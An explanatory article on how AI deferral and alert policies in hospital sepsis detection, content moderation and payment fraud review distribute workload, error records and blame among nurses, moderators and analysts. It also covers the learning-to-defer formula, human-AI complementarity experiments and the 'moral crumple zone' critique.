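# How AI deferral policies shift blame and workload onto nurses, content moderators and fraud analysts

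## What a deferral policy is and who is involved

A deferral policy is the rule that determines which cases an automated system settles by itself and which it passes to a person. Hospitals, online platforms and payment companies use such rules because they have more cases than their staff could judge, and because their models make mistakes that a person might catch. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites company figures showing that Facebook carried about 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers.

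Engineers usually judge a deferral policy by the combined accuracy of the machine and the person. The nurses, content moderators and fraud analysts who receive the cases also care about how many arrive, how hard they are, what they are allowed to do about them, and who is held responsible for mistakes.

### Three escalated cases

At two emergency departments in San Diego, a machine-learning model named COMPOSER scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next four hours. It updates the score hourly using the patient's laboratory results, vital signs and history. If the score crosses a preset threshold, an advisory with the model's main reasons appears the next time the nurse opens the patient's chart (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The nurse can answer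 that there is no suspicion of infection, that sepsis treatment or tests are already under way, or that the nurse will notify the physician immediately. Nurses left about 6% of the alerts unanswered and chose to notify the physician in roughly 55% of cases.

Patients tended to be treated sooner when the nurse notified the physician. In the researchers' regression, the expected time from triage to antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness was 7.7 hours if the nurse notified the physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse saw no sign of infection. Part of the gap presumably arises because nurses are more likely to call a physician about someone who looks ill, and the statistical adjustments may not fully account for this.

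In the social media moderation pipeline that Lykouris and Weng model, a classifier estimates how harmful a post is. The platform removes the post if the estimate is above an upper threshold, keeps it if the estimate is below a lower one, and queues it for human review if the estimate falls in between. While the post waits, the classifier's best guess determines whether it stays up. When a reviewer is free, they make the decision, which also becomes training data for the classifier. Long queues are harmful because people view most posts for only a limited time, so a late review may come after the audience has gone. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), Meta is rerouting more of its human review requests to large language models.

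The third case, a payment, comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), which uses an online merchant as its running example. A model decides most of the thousands of daily purchases, and analysts review the most difficult ones, perhaps 5% of the total. When the system blocks a purchase and sends it to an analyst, the analyst looks at the order, with the model's score as one piece of evidence, and either releases the payment or declines it. Releasing a fraudulent purchase leads to a loss that shows up later, but nobody finds out if the analyst declines an honest one, because a purchase can only prove fraudulent if it goes through.

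### Deferral, alerts and related terms

In a deferral, the system withholds its decision on a case and passes the case to a person. The post between the two thresholds is an example, even though a provisional guess stands in the meantime. In an alert, such as the sepsis advisory, the system flags a case and a person must respond, whether or not the system would have decided it. Escalation is the general word for both. Most of the clinical evidence concerns alerts, so the findings do not necessarily apply to systems that hand the whole decision to a person.

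The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) lists several forms of alert: dashboards, ranked worklists, messages to a team, and pop-up windows that block the screen until the user acknowledges them. Pop-ups of this kind were the most common form in practice.

Some hospital models come closer to deferral. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on COMPOSER, explains that the model labels a patient "indeterminate" when the data look too unlike anything in its training set. This happened in about 20% of the time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it, and it greatly reduced false alarms. But it is only partly a deferral, because no specific person has to take over the case. The researchers conceded that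 it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one.

An override is a person's decision to act against the system's output, as when an analyst releases a blocked payment or a nurse who sees no infection dismisses an infection alert. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a person. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) explains that at 90% coverage, people receive about a tenth of the cases. Workload also depends on the number of cases, so a merchant with 10,000 purchases a day still needs 500 reviews at 95% coverage.

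### From a confidence threshold to a model that picks the reviewer

The simplest deferral policy uses the model's confidence. A classifier gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the designer picks two cut-offs. A payment system might approve anything scoring 0.2 or below, decline anything scoring 0.9 or above, and send the rest to an analyst. Raising the upper cut-off to 0.95 would give the analysts more work without any change to the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a version in which an algorithm learns the two cut-offs from data.

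A designer can also choose the threshold to match the amount of review they are willing to pay for. Pesenti and colleagues did this in their test systems by choosing a target coverage, then finding the threshold that would produce it. In such a system, "uncertain" means something like "among the least certain tenth", regardless of the model's absolute confidence.

An alert usually needs only one cut-off, and lowering it catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The San Diego team set theirs so that COMPOSER would catch 80% of sepsis cases, and earlier tests at that setting suggested that about one alert in five would be correct. The right cut-off varies from place to place. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a product of Epic, a large American vendor of hospital records software, on 227,091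 patient encounters in four health systems. The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters were sepsis. A hospital that copied a neighbour's cut-off could get far too many alerts or miss most of its sepsis cases.

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the skill of the person who receives the case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. A threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) therefore train a classifier together with a "rejector", a second function that learns from past human decisions when the person is more likely to be right.

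With a team of people, the system also has to learn whom to ask. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built such a system for fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly, and an optimiser then assigns cases within each analyst's capacity. Without the capacity limits, an analyst who was better than all the others would get every case. The method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. All nine analysts were synthetic, so the experiment did not show how real analysts would tire or object to their workload.

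Such a system estimates how often each worker will be wrong, and on which kinds of cases. The designers intend these estimates for routing cases, but nothing technical stops an employer from using them to appraise staff.

### The learning-to-defer objective

Madras and colleagues wrote the aim down as a single quantity to minimise, and later work has largely kept its form. Take the system's errors on the cases it keeps, add the person's errors on the cases it passes on, and add a cost for each time it consults the person:

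$$L=\sum_{i\in K}\ell(m_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{i\in D}\big(\ell(h_i,y_i)+\gamma\big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of cases that the system keeps and $D$ is the set that it defers to the person. For case $i$, the true answer is $y_i$, the model's answer is $m_i$ and the person's is $h_i$. The function $\ell$ is the penalty for being wrong, and $\gamma$ is the added penalty for consulting the person. Mozannar and Sontag let $\gamma$ vary with the case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) covers several experts, so the second sum splits into one for each person available.

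Suppose every error counts as a loss of 1, and that on a given case the model has probability $q$ of being right and the person has probability $p$. The expected loss is $1-q$ if the system keeps the case and $1-p+\gamma$ if it defers, where $\gamma$ is the penalty for asking the person. The system should therefore defer when $p-\gamma\ge q$, meaning that the person's probability of being right exceeds the model's by at least $\gamma$.

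In an invented example, a system decides 900 of 1,000 payments itself and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 18 errors. It passes the 100 hardest to analysts, who get 10% of them wrong, which makes 10 more. If each consultation counts as 0.05 of an error, the total is 33. Had the model also decided the hard cases and got 30% of them wrong, the total would have been 48, so deferral is clearly better here. Yet the analysts' error rate is five times the model's, purely because they received the hardest cases.

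The formula gives the model's 18 errors and the analysts' 10 equal weight, and it has no term for who is blamed for each one. In a workplace, the analysts' 10 errors are attributed to individual people.

The formula also takes the person's accuracy as given. Madras and colleagues call the human decision-maker a "fixed, unknown black-box". Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that most existing methods keep this assumption although people tire. Their system assumes that accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls as cases accumulate. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography exercise with 197 radiologists, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) was about 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Both groups of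 researchers tested their methods on simulated experts, so the benefit to a real team is still unknown. Accuracy may also depend on which cases arrive, as Pesenti and colleagues found when they varied the mix in an experiment with 226 people.

If the consulting cost $\gamma$ is constant, it is the same for the hundredth case in a queue as for the first. Lykouris and Weng replace it with an estimate of congestion, based on how many similar posts are already waiting, and send a post to review only if the expected harm of relying on the classifier exceeds that estimate. This is an improvement for a busy platform, but the estimate covers only the delay to other posts and leaves out the reviewer's strain.

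### Who controls what

The vendor builds the model and decides which settings a customer can change. The deployer is the hospital, platform or bank that uses the system and employs or contracts the staff. Epic, the vendor of a sepsis prediction model, told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the newer version by August 2025. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for the first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), but each health system chooses its own after local testing. So if a ward gets too many alerts, the vendor and the hospital can each blame the other, because one built the model and the other chose the threshold.

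In San Diego the two roles nearly coincided, since university researchers built COMPOSER and the university's own hospitals ran it. The team sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. The nurses had some say, since the team surveyed them beforehand and adjusted the alert after their comments. The team also wrote the response rules, under which one click can silence the alert for most of a shift. The alert stays silent for 8 hours after an answer of "no infection suspected" and for 12 hours after either of the other answers.

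The deployer also controls staffing, which can change each worker's load even when the model and the threshold stay the same. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites a Guardian report in which Meta employees said in November 2026 that some moderation teams had only two-thirds or half of their former staff. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. Supervisors, such as charge nurses and team leads, divide the resulting work among the people on shift and make sure they follow the response rules.

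Frontline workers differ in how much they can do about a case. A fraud analyst can often release or decline the payment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026) describes children's wards where the alert goes to the assigned nurse, who informs the physician. The physician then rules sepsis in or out and orders treatment, so the nurse has to respond to the alert but doesn't make the final decision. The patient, user or customer has the most at stake and the least control, though Meta's users can appeal a decision.

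*From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions* (2026), a roadmap for intensive care, recommends that hospitals decide before the software goes live who receives results, who can override them and how staff document disagreements. The systematic review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) found that studies deal inconsistently with who gets the alerts, what threshold triggers them and whether staff can manage the load.

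### Four kinds of burden

The most visible burden is hours of work, which depends on the number of cases and the time each takes. This burden can be small, as in San Diego, where nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month. However, Wong and colleagues judged the alert burden of the Epic model to be high.

The errors an employer records against a worker are a separate burden, and the way they are collected skews the record. Mou and colleagues note that a deferring system can observe a person's accuracy only on the cases it sends to that person, which are often the hard ones. Fraud analysts' records are skewed further because employers eventually discover wrongly released payments but usually miss wrongly declined ones. An analyst who cared mainly about a clean record would have a reason to decline more payments.

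Blame means being held at fault by managers, colleagues, patients or the press, with or without a record. Workers may also blame themselves. In the studies that *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025) reviews, nurses and acute care physicians saw alerts as a support and considered the clinician ultimately responsible for clinical decisions.

Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or face a penalty under the law, is narrower than blame. Under vicarious liability, employers often pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. A nurse can therefore take the blame for a death, and lose a job over it, without owing damages.

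Workload and blame can move in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital raises its alert threshold and halves the number of alerts. The nurses save time, but each remaining alert is more likely to be right, so a nurse who dismisses one will find it harder to justify that decision.

People disagree about who ends up carrying these burdens. Supporters of deferral argue that it protects the public by putting a person on the hard cases, and that it relieves staff of the easy ones. Critics argue that it shields vendors and employers, because the last person to touch a case becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Others think the technology doesn't determine the outcome, which depends on how the deployer organises the work, including how many cases it sends to each person and what authority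 it gives them.

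## The view that deferral protects the public and relieves staff

Supporters of deferral argue that people and machines make different mistakes. If a system can identify which of its answers are doubtful, it can hand over only those and spare staff the routine cases. The person who takes a hard case can use information missing from the data, such as how a patient looks or what a customer says on the phone. The public also still has someone who can explain and reconsider a decision.

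Machine-learning researchers usually defend deferral on safety grounds. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) presents it as a promising way to keep clinical AI safe. Organizations that deploy AI also value the hours that deferral saves. Professional bodies care more about who makes the final decision. The American Nurses Association, for example, treats AI as a support for nurses' judgment, not a substitute for it.

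### Do people and systems make different mistakes?

Researchers speak of "complementarity" when a person and a system together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses two possible sources, differences in information and differences in ability. A deferral policy can exploit either. It can improve results even if the person is worse than the system overall, as long as they are better on the cases they receive.

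*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti to study the task of judging whether a picture contains an animal. Individual volunteers had been right about 96.1% of the pictures and the model about 97.2%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy to 99.4%, so the volunteers had the right answer for most of the pictures that the model got wrong. Both were wrong on the remaining 0.6%, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

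Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a similar overlap between people and large language models on forecasting and social-science questions. Asking the models to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. They also worked out when this matters for a person who receives an AI's prediction as advice and doesn't know how good it is. In their basic model, the person can be sure of gaining from the advice only if

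$$\gamma<\delta\,v$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth, and $v$ is the share of the variation in the person's own signal that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the person. Deferral is less demanding than this, because the person decides without advice and only has to beat the model on the cases that arrive.

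The advantage of combining a person with an AI may also be temporary. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person with AI help outperforms both the AI alone and the unaided person only while the AI is too weak to replace that person. The more their information overlaps, the smaller the range of AI ability over which this holds. Most of these experiments used older systems, so their results may overstate what a person adds to a current one.

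### What the person knows that the system does not

The best evidence on this point comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's predictions. Judged against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it dated from 2019 and used only the image. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the specialists' opinion by 4%, while the AI's predictions made no difference on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but reduced it when its prediction was uncertain.

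These results favour deferral over advice, since radiologists outperformed the AI on the cases where it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best division of labour for one type of finding, which gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate division reduced the cost of errors and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 cost of each reading. Radiologists still took part in about half the cases. No hospital ran this policy, and the calculation assumes that radiologists would read deferred cases the same way they read a random mix.

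Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists more widely. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a July 2025 article from the Radiological Society of North America, he said AI could not yet manage the range of tasks a senior medical resident handles.

Part of the radiologists' advantage could disappear. The algorithm lacked the clinical history because logistical and privacy problems make such records hard to obtain for training, but a hospital could let a newer system read the notes. Information that nobody has written down is harder to supply. A sepsis model like COMPOSER works from the patient's record, whereas a nurse may notice that the patient has become confused since breakfast.

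### Delegation, accuracy and satisfaction

Supporters want the system to decide which cases go to people, and some evidence supports this too. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, found that joint performance on a classification task improved when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI. The working-paper version, by Gupta (2019) and the same co-authors, attributes this to participants' poor judgment of their own ability, which kept them from applying the delegation strategy they had received even though they tried to follow it.

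In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) studied how delegation by an AI affects the people who receive the work. They recruited 196 people online to identify the object in each of 20 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. Their system delegated an image when it estimated that a person was more likely than its own classifier to identify the object correctly. One group received these images knowing that an AI had selected them, a second group received them without knowing, and a control group received images at random.

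| Group | Accuracy | Self-efficacy (1–7) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated images, informed | 84.5% | 5.29 | 3.65 |
| Delegated images, not informed | 83.7% | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 4.63 | 3.35 |

The model would have got only 60% of the delegated images right. Overall accuracy was 80.0% for people and the model together, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. Those figures imply that the system delegated about 17% of the images, so a large improvement on about a sixth of the work raised overall accuracy by about four points.

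People who received delegated images were more accurate and more satisfied largely because the images suited them better. Knowing about the delegation made no detectable difference. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task, but they measured both after the participants had finished, so satisfaction could have raised self-efficacy instead. The task took about ten minutes and required no expertise. A fraud analyst who spends all day on the purchases that are hardest for a model may well feel less capable, unless those purchases are easy for people.

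### How the wording of a deferral changes the decision

The cases in Bondi and colleagues' experiment were hard for people as well as for the model. The system deferred the roughly 1% of pictures with middling scores. Each of 198 online participants judged 80 of these pictures, half of which the model had got wrong. Each picture came with no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

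With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time, not much better than chance. Their accuracy rose to 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this. Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average, mainly because wrong predictions misled them. On pictures that the model had misclassified, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

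A short note was enough to improve people's accuracy here, which helps the case for deferral and contradicts the usual assumption that a person's accuracy is fixed. Later experiments changed the task instead of repeating it exactly, and their results are less encouraging.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians nine written cases each of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, about half the clinicians saw an AI model's estimates for all three conditions, and the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful estimates.

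On the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong estimates, and 55% when the model deferred. The difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant. However, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time under deferral, a statistically significant increase from 31% without AI.

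Some clinicians may have taken a withheld estimate as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Those who had used decision-support tools in their own practice missed only slightly more treatments than usual. Experience may explain this, but the group also contained more physicians and more older people. The setup also favored deferral, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong estimate, which no working system could do.

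The mix of cases passed to people can also affect their accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues found that three common deferral methods, set to pass on 10% of all chest X-rays, passed on between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class. They then asked people to sort pictures of galaxies. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures showed smooth ones, but only 62% when 90% did. They seem to have expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after a long run of identical answers.

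### How much relief staff get

Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would leave a conservation team with about 1,000 pictures a month to check instead of 109,000, and about 3 hours of work instead of 302. The 302 hours assumes ten seconds for every picture, but the same estimate allows only one second for an easy picture. If easy pictures take one second, the full set would take about 33 hours. The system would then save about 30 hours a month, which is still substantial but only a tenth of the saving originally estimated. Because deferral removes the quick cases first, the share of time it saves is smaller than the share of cases it removes.

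The remaining work may also be less pleasant. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, raise the broader worry that AI will take over tasks people enjoy and leave them to check its output. They asked 800 online participants to play managers and assign projects either to a worker or to an AI. Participants cared about the worker's enjoyment, but less as the stakes rose. It took about 3 points of enjoyment, on a scale up to 100, to outweigh one percentage point of accuracy at low stakes, and about 6 at high stakes. If real managers behave similarly, they would give less weight to the enjoyment of hospital staff than to that of people doing low-stakes work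 such as sorting holiday photos.

### Which members of the public get a person

Reviewers can correct a model's mistakes only in the cases it defers to them. On about 150,000 test pictures, Bondi and colleagues' model was wrong on about 42% of the 1,297 it deferred and about 2% of the rest. Roughly 550 mistakes went to people and 3,300 did not, so even perfect reviewers would have fixed only one mistake in seven. Deferring more pictures would have sent reviewers more of the mistakes, but also given them more work.

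The same limit applies to explanations. If a merchant sends 5% of its purchases to analysts, nobody reviews the other 95%. When the system declines one of those, the customer can't ask an analyst to explain the decision, because no analyst made it. The merchant could let customers appeal to an employee, but it would have to set that up separately.

### Should the professional be liable?

Another argument for holding the professional responsible is economic. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society spends as little as possible on accidents and prevention combined. At the moment of decision, the cheapest cost avoider may be the person handling the case, because the vendor can't look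 at the patient and the bank's managers can't phone every customer.

Suppose a system wrongly blocks a payment, costing the customer $200, and an analyst could discover the mistake with a five-minute call costing $5. The analyst is the cheapest avoider. But if the model makes the same mistake with 10,000 customers a year who have recently moved house, the calls would cost $50,000. If the vendor could retrain the model for $20,000, the vendor would be the cheapest avoider, even though an analyst could have caught each mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a related distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which developers or others change the system or the way people work with it.

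Even for a single mistake, the argument holds only if the professional has the time, information and authority to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues write that a person who intervenes must understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it, and they warn against giving people responsibility without that power. If the analyst has two minutes per purchase, a five-minute call leaves other purchases unreviewed. An analyst who can't see the customer's recent change of address may not know that a call is worthwhile. A nurse who must refer a sepsis alert to a physician, as on the children's wards in Qatar, can pass on a concern quickly but can't order the antibiotics.

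In such cases the deployer can often prevent the harm more easily, by adding staff, showing them more of the record or changing who may act. Supporters could reply that liability would give professionals a stronger reason to demand those changes, but frontline staff have little say over them.

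## The view that deferral shields vendors and employers

Critics of deferral doubt that vendors and employers will make such changes without pressure. If the person who receives a case also takes the blame for it, these companies have less reason to improve the system. They may also gain by passing on cases the system would have handled better. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that required human review often works as a liability shield, because an organisation that can point to a review step has both a legal defence and someone to blame.

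There is good evidence that people sometimes take the blame for failures they barely controlled, but much less evidence that companies arrange this on purpose or that the public ends up worse off.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

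One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when a filter clogged. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators' other readings suggested too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

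The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is closer to deferral, because the automation handed over control when it could no longer fly the plane. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the pilots got from the system and gaps in their training, but American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

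Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so only the pilot can fail after a handover. A deferral policy can assign errors in a similar way. If a fraud model refers a purchase it can't classify to an analyst, and the analyst gets it wrong, the error goes on the analyst's record and the model's error rate stays the same.

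Elish's most recent case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and using it disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who may have been streaming a television show, could be charged.

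Elish's argument concerns how the American press and public assign blame, not who is legally liable. Elish writes that a crumple zone can arise "accidentally or intentionally". Elish does not claim that the operators were innocent, and accepts that those at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The argument is also not against automation, which has made flying much safer.

Some failures of automated systems don't lead to blame for the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The cause was a software error, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the technicians could detect the malfunction only when patients complained of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault.

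This suggests that workers are most exposed to blame when people judge a failure quickly and the worker seems to have had a chance to prevent it. A deferral always gives the worker that chance, at least in theory. But most mistakes in a fraud department are never reported in the news, so the blame would have to come from managers and customers, whom Elish did not study. Elish also chose the accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

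Blame doesn't always stay with the operator. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Boeing at first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it. But when the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. Neither helmsman had noticed that the wrong station had control of the steering, because the ship's new navigation system displayed that information in very small type. The Navy later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the system.

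### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green focuses on the stage before an accident, when a government decides whether to use an algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight, including 23 laws and bills. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

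Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, partly because they rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice. Requiring oversight still makes the algorithm look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person has the final say, and when the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can hold that person responsible. Green would instead make the agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

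This criticism only partly applies to deferral. Green writes about people who decide whether to follow an algorithm's prediction. In a deferral, the person may see no prediction, which removes one reason for relying on the machine too much. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians did somewhat better when the model withheld a wrong estimate than when it showed one. Green's point about appearances applies more directly, because a merchant can advertise human review even if its analysts see only 5% of purchases.

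According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), bills that require a human in the loop in particular sectors are a significant new trend in the United States, and in 2026 Washington State passed a law requiring a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Unions and labour advocates support these provisions because they protect jobs. Some review steps therefore exist because workers asked for them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that employers always add them to shield themselves.

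### Why organisations put a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues, who are legal scholars, complain that lawmakers rarely say what the human in the loop is supposed to do. They distinguish nine possible roles. A person might correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, or respect the dignity of those affected. The person might also be there to answer for the outcome, show that somebody has done something about the risk, slow the system down, preserve a human job, or help users deal with the system. One person often fills several of these roles at once.

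The powers a person needs depend on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who only explains decisions needs to understand the system but doesn't need the power to overrule it. Someone whose role is to absorb liability needs no power. Crootof and colleagues, like Gaube and colleagues, tie responsibility to having the means to make the decision, so a useful test of a deferral policy is whether the nurse or analyst has what the stated role requires.

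The law can reward companies for including a person even if that person is ineffective. Crootof and colleagues note that when a physician follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, the physician is more likely to be liable than the developer, although the law is unsettled. This encourages developers to build tools that advise physicians rather than diagnose patients. IDx-DR is one of the few systems that make diagnoses on their own, so its developer carries malpractice insurance.

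Regulation can have a similar effect. In the United States, software that supports a clinician's decision can escape regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The team behind Sepsis Watch, an alert system at Duke University, worked with officials to make sure that it qualified. Regulation therefore affected how the team positioned the tool, but the team was trying to keep it out of a regulatory category, and nothing in the episode suggests that the team wanted clinicians to take the blame.

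Employers sometimes have an incentive to remove human reviewers. YouTube took down more than 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, about 5.7 million of them through automated flagging. American law generally protects platforms from liability for removing legal content, so human reviewers are expensive and add little legal protection. The shielding argument is weaker for content moderators in the United States than for hospital staff, because moderators' employers have less liability to pass on.

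### Evidence from workplaces

In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reviewed published studies and reports on AI in American social work, home health care and school teaching, and drew on more than ten years of their own work with people in these jobs. They argue that employers and developers underrate the skills these jobs require, partly because women have long done most of the work. In their account, this leads to tools that don't fit the jobs, and when the tools disappoint, people think even less of the workers.

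They identify six ways in which this happens:

- developers misunderstand the workers' expertise
- managers' needs take priority over workers' needs
- designers leave the workers out
- evaluations favour the AI over the workers
- workers can't refuse to use the tool
- workers get unwarranted blame when it fails

Their social work case shows that workers with a formal power to disagree may not be free to use it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gives call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for a child who may be being maltreated. The model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, but screeners are trained and legally required to assess immediate danger. The agency required screeners to use the tool and expected them not to disagree with it too often. They feared for their jobs, so they saved their disagreements for the families who seemed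 to need them most. One worker said that staff who gave feedback about a score usually got only an explanation of why it was right. Judges who receive similar scores about defendants can ignore them without risking their jobs.

Most of the evidence of blame in this research concerns teachers, whom developers and school districts called too old, uninterested or incompetent to use classroom technology. They were blamed for failing to adopt a product, not for making a decision that harmed someone. None of the three cases is a deferral in the strict sense, and the review contains little about hospital nurses. The researchers chose occupations they already knew and had no comparison group, so they can't tell how much of the blame is due to the low status of the work.

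Marta Choroszewicz spent two and a half years doing fieldwork in two Finnish organisations that were trying out three generative AI tools for administrative and frontline work. Choroszewicz found five mechanisms that turned users into moral crumple zones. The organisations assumed that users would oversee the tools and answer for the results. The tools were immature but marketed as "sparring buddies". Users had to learn by trial and error and knew little about how the tools were built. The output was persuasive even when wrong, so users had to stay constantly alert. Elish described how people assign blame after an accident, whereas Choroszewicz shows how users can become responsible before anything has gone wrong. Users of these tools have to check all the output, while a person who receives a deferral at least knows which cases need attention.

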